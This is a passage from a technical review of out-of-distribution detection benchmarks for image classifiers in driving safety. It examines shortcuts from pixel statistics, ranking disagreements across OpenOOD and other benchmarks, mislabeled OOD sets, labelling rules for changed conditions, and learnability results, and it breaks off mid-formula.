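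### A recent detector built on patch statistics

Low-level cues may also matter for current detectors and larger photographs. Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) built *DisCoPatch*, an ImageNet detector that uses no class labels. They trained a network to distinguish patches of real ImageNet photographs from a generative model's imitations, many of which lack fine detail. To score an image, they cut out 64 patches, normalise the network's internal values using their mean and spread across those patches, and average the outputs.

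The AUROC was 95.8% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set of photographs from other ImageNet classes, where the best of eight competing detectors reached 89.4%. On NINCO it was 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for the best competitor.

The network separates known classes from unknown ones surprisingly well for one trained without classes. Unfamiliar objects may have unfamiliar textures, but the separation could also come from how the images were resized. The normal photographs came from a public copy of ImageNet already resized to 256 pixels, while the OOD images came from another repository and were resized separately. If the resizing methods differed, they could have left the kind of fine-grained difference that this detector responds to. Resizing the original files of both collections with the same program would test this conjecture.

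A side experiment by Caetano and colleagues gives some reason to check for shortcuts. They scored whole images in batches that contained either only normal or only OOD images, and normalised over the batch. The near-OOD AUROC was 64.9% for single images and 100.0% for batches of 256. A few hundred images are thus enough to identify the collection they came from, although their average also reflects content, such as how many of them show animals. Caetano and colleagues call the network's reliance on batch statistics a shortcut.

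### Simple images that detectors miss

After all this, one might expect detectors to catch anything whose pixels look sufficiently strange. The unit tests that Bitterwolf and colleagues issued with NINCO show that many do not. There are 17 of them, each with 400 artificial images:

- plain black, white, grey or coloured images
- three broad bands of colour, or many horizontal or vertical stripes
- several kinds of random noise, some of it blurred into soft clouds or blobs
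- real ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours but destroys the picture

The images copy the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet photographs, so the detector cannot recognise them by their format.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran these tests on 26 ImageNet classifiers, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of its images. The Mahalanobis distance, its variant relative Mahalanobis, and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the classifiers. ViM measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary. On one ConvNeXt network, ViM accepted 41.5% of NINCO's natural OOD images on average, better than the 47.2% for maximum softmax probability. But it also accepted every black, white and grey image, while maximum softmax accepted none. The Mahalanobis distance passed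 the same three tests on a vision transformer, so the result depends on the network as well as the score.

A black image probably activates few features, so its feature vector may fall in a region that a feature-based score rates as normal, however different the pixels are. Passing all the unit tests would also prove little about detecting unfamiliar objects, because a rule that flags images with unusually small or large compressed files would catch the plain images and the raw noise but miss the dog.

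### A control for pixel statistics

A benchmark can measure how much of its result simple cues might explain. The experiment needs a second detector that uses only pixel statistics, and has four steps:

1. For every image, compute a few numbers that say nothing about which objects it shows, such as the compressed file size, the mean and variance of each colour channel, the average difference between neighbouring pixels and the share of black pixels.
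2. Fit a simple detector, such as a Mahalanobis distance, to these numbers on normal training images only. Compute its AUROC on the benchmark pair, next to that of the real detector.
3. Go back to the original files of both collections and give them the same cropping, resizing and compression. Run both detectors again.
4. Select normal and OOD images whose remaining statistics match, and measure how well the real detector separates those.

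Processing normal images the same way the OOD collection was originally processed also helps. If the detector under test flags these images, it is responding to the processing.

Serrà and colleagues' results include a rough version of the second step, with PNG file size as the only statistic. CIFAR-10 is the normal set in every row, and all figures are AUROCs. The file-size column reports the AUROC for whichever direction, small or large, gives the higher value.

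| OOD set | PNG file size alone | Glow likelihood | Glow corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| SVHN house numbers | 92.3% | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 64.4% | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 58.6% | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 54.8% | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 58.2% | 73.6% |

File size works best at separating CIFAR-10 from the two digit collections, which are both far-OOD sets in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark. On the house-number collection, file size alone beats the 89.9% that ODIN reached in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' threshold experiment. On the near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, file size is barely better than chance, although Serrà and colleagues note that these two sets share some classes with CIFAR-10. The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results may therefore partly reflect differences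 in file size.

The comparison slightly overstates how well file size works, because choosing the better direction requires knowing the anomalies. A two-sided rule, which flags images that are either much more or much less likely than usual, doesn't require that knowledge. When Serrà and colleagues applied one to Glow's likelihood, the AUROC was still 84.5% on house numbers, but on celebrity faces it was 45.8%, slightly worse than chance.

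The results on traffic signs are more encouraging. File size reaches 64.4% and the corrected likelihood 93.1%, so the model must be using something besides file size. That could be the shapes of the signs or another simple statistic such as colour, so the control should include several such statistics.

A high score for the control also does not prove that a real detector uses the cue. The energy score missed most of the house numbers in Magesh and colleagues' test, so it can hardly have made full use of the difference in file size. But if a trivial rule scores 92%, a detector's 95% on the same pair of datasets is, by itself, weak evidence that it recognises unfamiliar objects.

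Matching the images gives stronger evidence but has limits. If the file sizes followed two Gaussian distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 92.3% would mean an overlap of about 31%, so only about three in ten images could be matched. Almost no MNIST images could be matched, so that dataset pair cannot show whether a detector uses content. Matching can also remove real differences in content. House-number images compress well partly because walls and digits are simple, and matching on colour makes an orange traffic cone harder to detect than it would be on a road.

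### When a low-level cue is a useful signal

Developers of safety monitors can reply that they want a detector to notice low-level changes. If mud covers the lens, the sensor fails or fog rolls in, the change in pixel statistics is the anomaly. Simple statistics also take little compute and are easy to explain. One runway monitor, discussed later, uses only four image properties.

DisCoPatch shows how well this can work. Caetano and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, including fog, blur, noise and changed brightness, at five strengths. Its AUROC averaged 97.2%, against 91.3% for the best competitor and 70.5% for MOODv2, a large detector that did well on far-OOD sets. On the weakest brightness change, MOODv2 scored 54.2%, close to chance. However, the damaged copies are separate files with their own cropping and compression,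 so this result also needs the control of checking undamaged photographs saved and resized the same way, which should not be flagged.

An image statistic that helps detect anomalies can still push a score in the wrong direction. Fog lowers contrast, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that lowering contrast raises the likelihood, so a detector that flags only low likelihoods might treat a foggy frame as especially normal. A covered lens would be worse, because their CIFAR-10 model needed only 0.589 bits per dimension for images of a single colour, far fewer than for real photographs.

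An image statistic can be a signal or a shortcut, depending on the anomaly the developer wants to catch. Blur is a signal when the anomaly is a camera that has lost focus, but a shortcut when the OOD photographs are blurry only because someone enlarged them. Pasted or rendered objects can introduce similar artefacts into driving tests. Developers can check for shortcuts by recording the same stretch of road with the same camera, with and without the anomaly. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a dog measuring 100 by 80 pixels covers 0.4% of the image. It would hardly change the file size, average colour or contrast, whereas fog would change all three.

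## Near-OOD tests and whether rankings carry over

A developer who distrusts the exact AUROC values could still use a benchmark to choose between detectors, provided the one that does best on the benchmark also does best on the road. If rankings differ between benchmarks, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to the road. Near-OOD sets are good for checking this because their images closely resemble the training data, so simple statistics such as file size are much less helpful for telling the two apart.

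### The OpenOOD benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 to compare detectors under one set of rules. It supports 40 methods. Twenty of them are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a score from a classifier that someone has already trained. Another 14 change the training, and six are data augmentations, which alter the training images. There are four standard benchmarks:

| Normal images (ID) | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
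|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K, all 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | The same three |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs that human labellers judged to show none of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes.

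Many detectors have settings to tune, so Zhang and colleagues hold back 1,000 normal images for each CIFAR benchmark and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K. They also hold back some OOD images from collections used in the test, but with classes that do not appear in it. For CIFAR, these images come from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set, and for ImageNet-1K they come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set. Tuning on ImageNet-1K may therefore favour settings that suit far-OOD images.

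The CIFAR groups are a fairer test of whether resemblance makes anomalies hard to detect, because they are based on content, while the ImageNet groups are based on how hard each set was for detectors. On CIFAR-10, nearly every method does worse on near-OOD images, as expected. On CIFAR-100, at least seven of the 20 post-hoc detectors do worse on far-OOD images. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD, a gap several times larger than the variation between training runs. A person could tell a house number from CIFAR-100's objects more easily than another small photograph of an object, but this does not predict which images a detector will separate more accurately.

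### Near against far on ImageNet

Nineteen post-hoc detectors have results on ImageNet-1K, all with the same ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The table shows nine of them, with their ranks among the 19.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Rank | Far-OOD AUROC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 1 | 95.7% | 1 |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 2 | 93.7% | 2 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.1% | 3 | 87.6% | 13 |
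| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 4 | 86.4% | 14 |
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 7 | 85.2% | 15 |
| Energy | 75.9% | 8 | 89.5% | 9 (tied) |
| ViM | 72.1% | 14 | 92.7% | 3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 15 | 90.2% | 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 17 | 74.3% | 17 |

ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values, and ASH, which removes many of the features and rescales the rest, lead on both near-OOD and far-OOD tests. The ranking of the other methods changes a great deal between the two groups. For example, ViM scores more than seven points above maximum softmax on far-OOD but four points below it on near-OOD.

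Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement. With $d_i$ as the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks and $n$ as the number of detectors, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For the 19 detectors, the squared rank differences add up to 659.5, which gives $\rho = 0.42$. Much of that agreement comes from four detectors that do badly on both groups, and without them $\rho$ is −0.17.

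Zhang and colleagues instead plot near-OOD against far-OOD AUROC and call the two roughly proportional, so that improving one is likely to help the other. The linear correlation for the same 19 detectors is 0.90, which supports them. But this correlation also depends on the four weak detectors, which lie far from the rest on both axes. Without them, it is about −0.1. Either group of test sets can therefore be used to separate bad detectors from decent ones, but the benchmark is much less useful for choosing among decent detectors, which is the choice developers face.

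The 13 detectors between the top two and the bottom four rank in nearly opposite orders on near-OOD and far-OOD tests ($\rho = -0.81$). This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because leaving out the detectors that rank similarly on both is bound to lower the correlation. Still, most of the detectors that do relatively well on near-OOD use the logits or softmax, while ViM, nearest neighbours and several others that use the features directly do relatively well on far-OOD. A close-up of a texture may push the features in directions that the training images hardly use, which ViM is designed to detect, whereas an image of an unknown dog breed probably uses the same directions as images of the known breeds.

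Changing how a network is trained can also raise its near-OOD score while lowering its far-OOD score. Zhang and colleagues tested ASH on networks trained with each of the six data augmentations. All six raised its near-OOD AUROC, but all except AugMix lowered its far-OOD AUROC. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2% on near-OOD, the best result in their comparison, and from 95.7% to 96.1% on far-OOD. With maximum softmax, the two scores mostly rose together.

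ASH is a safe choice on this network, where it ranks first in both groups, but its lead does not carry over to every dataset and architecture. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet, its near-OOD AUROC is 75.3%, almost 13 points below maximum softmax. Nearest neighbours is the best post-hoc detector in that setting, although it ranks near the bottom on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also found that ASH and ReAct perform much worse on vision transformers than on ResNets, while relative Mahalanobis performs better.

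### Generated near-OOD images

The most direct evidence that rankings do carry over comes from Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They avoided the choice of a second dataset by generating the anomalies from the training set. Their generator learned to make images that look similar to training images but belong to none of the known classes. To measure the latter, they ran each image through $T$ trained classifiers and computed the mutual information

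$$I(x) = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(y \mid x)\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\big[p_t(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. $I(x)$ is high when the individual classifiers are confident but disagree with each other. For ImageNet, they kept images with values between 0.4 and 0.8, which excludes both images that look like a known class and images that are too strange.

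The generated images were harder than the usual test sets. With softmax entropy as the score, the best of four vision transformers dropped from an AUROC of 91.4% on ImageNet-O, an existing OOD set, to 84.7% on the generated images, and the weakest dropped from 84.9% to 77.0%. The four models ranked in the same order on both sets. Mukhoti and colleagues report that the order was also broadly the same in their CIFAR experiments, and conclude that a developer might not need a real OOD dataset.

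This is good evidence about networks but weak evidence about detectors. The experiments compare many networks using only a handful of scores, and on ImageNet the only scores are softmax confidence and softmax entropy, which are closely related. A better network can improve every score, but two scores on the same network can still swap ranks, as ViM and maximum softmax do. The generated images also look like oddly arranged patches of known objects, and nothing like them appears on a road. Mukhoti and colleagues openly assume that conventional benchmarks reflect real-world performance, and they validate their own benchmark by its agreement with those. If the assumption is false, the agreement shows only that the two kinds of test produce similar rankings.

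### Known objects in the "unknown" sets

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from wrong labels. An OOD set for ImageNet should contain none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this in 400 random images from each of the common sets, ignoring unclear cases.

| OOD set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
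| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

In some cases the whole category overlaps with a known class, as the Places category "hayfield" does with the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a zebra in the texture category "striped".

These errors penalise the better detector. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a missed anomaly. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the picture as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the benchmark counted that as a success.

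Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the images with known objects and measured the share of anomalies that a vision transformer accepted at the usual 95% threshold. On Species, it fell by 25.6 points for maximum softmax and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The cleaning made both detectors look better and widened the gap between them. Before the cleaning, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species contained a known object.

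The figure for SSB-hard matters most here, because it is one of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmarks. If a share $q$ of the "anomalies" are really known objects and score like normal images, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.416$, the limit is 79%, with a sampling error of two or three points from the sample of 400. NINCO has no such limit, so a perfect detector would average about 90% over the two near-OOD sets. A detector could exceed the 79% limit, because a known object half hidden in the background may well get a higher score than a typical normal image.

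DisCoPatch, the detector built on patch statistics, reached a surprising 95.8% on SSB-hard. To reach that score, even if it ranked every true anomaly perfectly, it would also have to rank the known objects in SSB-hard above ordinary ImageNet photographs about 90% of the time. A detector seems unlikely to do this by recognising unfamiliar objects. It seems more likely that DisCoPatch recognises which collection an image came from, which was the suspicion about resizing.

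Other leading scores are lower. HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, a leaderboard, lists 84.0% for ISH and 81.4% for SCALE, both with a ResNet-50. Their FPR95 values are 55.7% and 59.8%, so at that threshold each method misclassifies more than half of either the in-distribution or the OOD images, depending on the definition of FPR95. Wizwand's *near ood detection*, another leaderboard, lists best results of 85.3% on ImageNet-200, 89.8% on CIFAR-100 and 94.8% on CIFAR-10.

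Outlier exposure, which trains the network on additional images that it should treat as unknown, leads on CIFAR-10. Its score there is the one Zhang and colleagues had already reported. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached 88.3% on near-OOD but only 81.4% on far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra training images, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. A car developer would get the same benefit only by guessing roughly what the anomalies will look like.

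Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every NINCO image and removed those that were ambiguous or showed any part of a known object. They chose the 64 classes to be varied and challenging, and point out that nobody can draw a random sample from all the concepts a model might encounter. A mean over NINCO therefore depends on the classes they chose and does not estimate a detection rate in use. Their rule also does not fit driving, because a frame with a dog and a car in it contains a known object and so would not count as OOD. Road benchmarks have to label objects or pixels instead, and unlabelled objects cause similar errors there.

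### The same detector on 56 networks

Most comparisons use one network for each dataset. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They used eight OOD sets in four categories. The near and far sets came from OpenOOD, the "extreme" sets were two datasets of digits and clothes, and the "synthetic" category consisted of the artificial unit tests released with NINCO.

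They used an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in AUROC into parts that each factor explains.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Combination of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The remaining quarter covers the network alone, the detector alone and the combination of each with the OOD category. The 34.2% mostly reflects that some categories are harder for all detectors and networks, which does not affect rankings. The 21.1% share does affect them because it measures how much a detector's advantage depends on the network, and it is much larger than the share for the detector alone or the network alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, this share rose from 21.1% to 33.4%. They attribute the increase to the fact that all detectors struggle on near-OOD images, which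 hides some of the differences between them.

ASH, ReAct and SCALE did best, or nearly so, on the network with the original training method, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely. Gram, which uses statistics from early as well as late layers, averaged 6.5 and was more consistent, but it is one of the four weak detectors in OpenOOD's ImageNet table. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation of Gram, which follows the original method and includes the intermediate layers. They also included the extreme and synthetic images, which may suit Gram. Whichever difference explains the gap, a detector can move from near the bottom of a ranking to near the top without any change to its underlying idea.

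A more accurate classifier does not always detect OOD inputs better, either. Averaged over detectors, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the original network's 76.2% and then fell slightly. Many of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network more robust to deliberately altered images but somewhat less accurate, so the rise may reflect that method more than accuracy in general.

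The study covers one architecture in depth, with only a preliminary check on vision transformers. But a car's perception network will differ from the original ResNet-50 by more than its training method. Krumpl and colleagues recommend that developers with customised networks either use detectors based on distances or feature statistics, which were more stable, or run their own comparison. Running their own comparison seems safer, since it also lets developers choose relevant test images.

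### Harder tests for vision-language models

Newer detectors often use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A developer can give it class names as text, and some detectors add text that stands for "none of these". In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual far-OOD sets no longer distinguish between these detectors, and that OOD images from another collection introduce differences in style.

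Their ImageNet-X benchmark therefore splits ImageNet itself into 500 known and 500 unknown classes. They group classes by their parent in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and divide each group between the two halves. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. The 1,000 classes have 558 parents, so at least 116 classes are their parent's only child and have no sibling in the other half. Even so, this is a cleaner test of semantic shift than most, since all images come from one source.

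They also used photographs from wildlife cameras. There, 91 species counted as known, while 90 other species and empty frames counted as unknown. Four of the nine detectors show how much the results differ:

| Detector | Usual far-OOD sets | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 61.6% |
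| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 57.6% |
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 76.4% |

NegLabel comes first of the nine on the far-OOD sets and eighth on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt wins ImageNet-X and comes last on the wildlife cameras.

Across all nine detectors, the rank correlation between the far-OOD column and the SSB-hard and NINCO column is 0.85, the strongest evidence in these studies that near and far rankings agree. The far-OOD column's correlation is only 0.22 with ImageNet-X and 0.12 with the wildlife cameras. ImageNet-X, the most careful of the near-OOD tests, has a correlation of −0.43 with the wildlife cameras. With nine detectors, a correlation must reach about 0.7 in magnitude to be unlikely by chance, so these results do not establish that the rankings reverse. They also do not show that a ranking on ImageNet predicts one on a working camera.

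The classifiers' low accuracy weakens the wildlife result. They named the right species at most 45% of the time, and at most 15% without example images for training. A detector can hardly recognise an unknown animal if the network can barely identify the known ones. A carmaker's network would be much better at its own classes, and rankings might transfer better between such networks. Noda and colleagues also tested the detectors on satellite photographs, where they all scored between 51% and 57%, close to chance.

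### When near-OOD detection is possible at all

Theory gives some reason to expect near-OOD detection to remain hard. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the share of normal inputs that a detector $h$ flags, and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of anomalies it accepts. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is anomalous, its total error is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Roughly speaking, OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal examples and no anomalies, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every kind of anomaly under consideration. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that, when $\alpha$ is unknown, this requires

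$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $\inf$ means the lowest achievable value. A detector that never raises a flag has $R_{\text{in}} = 0$, and one that always does has $R_{\text{out}} = 0$, so the right side is zero if both are available. Now suppose some images could be either normal or anomalous, such as a distant smudge that might be a pedestrian or a deer. No detector can get both errors to zero, so the left side is positive and the condition fails.

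Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that OOD detection is not always learnable, even when no image can be both normal and anomalous. However many normal images an algorithm has seen, there are gaps between them, and those images alone cannot show whether a gap contains a rare kind of pedestrian, which would be normal, or an unfamiliar animal, which would be an anomaly.

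Detection is learnable if every anomaly lies at least a fixed distance $\tau$ from every normal input. If the normal inputs also lie in a bounded region, Garov and Chaudhuri show that one can state in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. Fang and colleagues use such a distance to define far-OOD, and report that the nearest-neighbour detector then approaches the lowest possible error under some further conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a minimum distance if normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either varies smoothly. Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-OOD detection in general an open question, because some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap.

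These worst-case results do not rule out a detector that works well on the particular animals and debris that appear on roads, and the NINCO scores show that detection well above chance is possible. But the positive results depend on properties of the anomalies, such as the distance $\tau$, that a developer cannot check for objects nobody has recorded. The distance also depends on whether one measures it between images or between a network's features.

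## Whether changed conditions should be flagged or handled

A detector that perfectly separates unknown animals from known ones could still be a nuisance in a car if it also raised a flag whenever it rained. Whether that flag is a mistake depends on how the benchmark labels familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a pedestrian in rain, at night or behind a dirty lens. Researchers use three contradictory rules for labeling these cases.

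### Three labelling rules

Under the "always normal" rule, a pedestrian in rain is still a pedestrian, so flagging one is a false alarm. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed three benchmarks around this rule. They object that earlier tests either left out changes in appearance or treated them as OOD, although machine learning is supposed to generalise beyond the training data. In one of their benchmarks, a network learns from handwritten digits, and photographed house numbers count as normal. A network that has seen only handwriting probably misreads many house numbers, but the detector must still treat them as normal.

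Input monitoring uses the opposite rule, "always anomalous". Flagging an image is correct whatever the network would have predicted, because the image differs from the training data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this rule to the same OpenOOD detectors that other papers test under "always normal". *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* counts three weather transformations and four kinds of deliberate attack as OOD.

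In failure detection, an input is anomalous only if the network gets it wrong, so the same rainy image can be normal for one network and anomalous for another. An unknown object is always anomalous, because none of the network's classes is correct.

An invented example with seven images shows how much the choice matters. The network was trained to recognize only cars and pedestrians. Detector C reacts mainly to changed appearance, and detector D reacts mainly to unfamiliar objects.

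| Image | Network's answer | Score from C | Score from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in rain | Right | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Pedestrian at night | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Car through a dirty lens | Right | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Dog on a clear day | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Pedestrian on a clear day | Right | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Car on a clear day | Right | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Another car on a clear day | Right | 0.10 | 0.10 |

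Under "always normal", the dog is the only anomaly. Detector C ranks it above the three clear-day images but below the three in changed conditions, so its AUROC is 50%. Under "always anomalous", the four images C ranks highest are the four anomalies, so its AUROC is 100%. If only errors count as anomalies, the anomalies are the dog and the pedestrian at night, and C ranks seven of the ten pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 70%.

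| Rule for changed conditions | AUROC of C | AUROC of D |
|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 50% | 100% |
| Always anomalous | 100% | 58% |
| Anomalous only if the model errs | 70% | 90% |

### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues included the "always normal" rule in OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the OOD sets as they were and added three collections to the normal images:

- 10,000 of the artificially damaged images in ImageNet-C
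- ImageNet-R, with drawings, paintings and other renditions of known classes
- ImageNet-V2, with newly collected photographs of the known classes

The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points on ImageNet-1K. The table shows four of them. SHE compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and MOS trains the network to sort classes into groups first.

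| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Against the added images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 50% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60% |

The last column follows from the other two. AUROC is an average over pairs, and the full-spectrum test has about 50,000 added normal images next to 45,000 ordinary ones, so

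$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} \approx \frac{45\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{standard}} + 50\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{added}}}{95}$$

For maximum softmax, this gives 47%, so a familiar object whose appearance has changed is slightly more likely than not to get a higher unfamiliarity score than an object of an unknown class.

The four detectors also rank in exactly the opposite order on the two tests. However, the gaps on the standard test are small, and Zhang and colleagues singled out MOS because its drop was the smallest. Some leads hold on the full-spectrum test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a version of ASH, the leader on the standard ImageNet test, again does best there among similar methods.

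Zhang and colleagues give two reasons not to flag changed appearance. A blurry image of a dog still shows a dog, and the system usually ignores the classifier's answer when an image is flagged, which wastes the classifier's ability to generalise.

Their own figures weaken this argument. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on the ordinary images and 54.4% once the added images were included. By the same arithmetic as above, it must have been about 35% on the added images alone. The classifier therefore gets nearly two thirds of the added images wrong, but a detector has to pass them all as normal. A detector that flagged the misclassified images would lose points for giving a useful warning.

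Training the classifier with AugMix to make it more robust improved both classification and OOD detection. Accuracy on the full set of normal images rose to 57.5%, and the near-OOD AUROC of SHE rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum result in the comparison.

Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove the effect of appearance from the score instead. Their method, SEM, estimates one density $p(x)$ from the network's last features and another, $p(x_n)$, from the mean and spread of each channel in its first layer, which mostly reflect style. The score, where high values mean normal, is

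$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

The subtraction isolates content only if content and style are independent. On a road they often aren't, since people use umbrellas in the rain and headlights at night.

### Which kind of change detectors respond to

Finding out what detectors react to requires images of unknown objects that look as though they came from the training collection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, assembled 31,807 such images in 637 classes from ImageNet's parent collection. They removed classes that overlap with the known ones in meaning or are hard to tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins. They also removed all organisms, because the class hierarchy for living things is unreliable, so the set is of little use for testing detectors on unfamiliar animals.

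One experiment compared these unknown objects with the drawings and paintings in ImageNet-R. The researchers split each collection into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet image, measured with a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the changed style more readily than the unknown objects. This supports the claim that these detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift, but the distances depend on the network used to measure them.

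Another experiment used untrained networks with random weights. Training cannot have made any image more familiar than another, so a detector should score at chance, about 50%, as it did on the unknown objects. But the detectors rated strongly blurred images as more anomalous than ordinary ones and noisy images as less anomalous, so they were responding to pixel patterns that had nothing to do with training.

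The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and maximum softmax ranked it as more normal than 95.3% of the unknown objects. ViM had ranked the original photograph as more normal than over 99% of those objects, but after the zoom this fell to 61.6%. This is only one picture, but a car's camera produces the same change whenever the car approaches something.

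Finally, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky scored the same detectors under two labelling rules. With ImageNet-R as the familiar images and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown ones, the AUROCs averaged over 13 networks were:

| Detector | Changed style always normal | Anomalous only if the model errs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| ASH-B | 46.2% | 71.7% |
| Energy | 38.9% | 66.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 36.9% | 52.7% |
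| ViM | 35.9% | 67.1% |

Maximum softmax goes from slightly worse than chance to fairly useful, even though the scores it assigns don't change. All nine detectors in the study scored below 50% under the first rule.

Without changed conditions, the choice of rule matters less but can still reverse a ranking. When detectors had to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, one that uses the largest logit beat maximum softmax by 0.7 points at finding new classes but lost to it by 2.8 points at finding errors. The two ranked the unknown objects almost identically. The largest logit gained its small lead by scoring misclassified known objects as more normal, and a safety monitor should do the opposite.

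### Unknown objects in the same bad weather

The full-spectrum tests include fog and blur in their normal images, but most of their unknown objects appear in clean photographs. The tests therefore largely leave out a common case in driving, where an unknown object, such as a dog, appears in fog.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same 15 kinds of damage, at the highest strength, to both known and unknown images. Detectors that compare an input with stored training statistics dropped to an AUROC of around 50% on ImageNet. The damage had moved all the images away from the training data, so distance from that data no longer separated known images from unknown ones.

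But the groups were still separable from each other. The researchers' method, DART, keeps two running averages of the features of recent images, one for those it takes to be known and one for those it takes to be unknown. With $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{unknown}}$ as an image's distances to these averages, the score is

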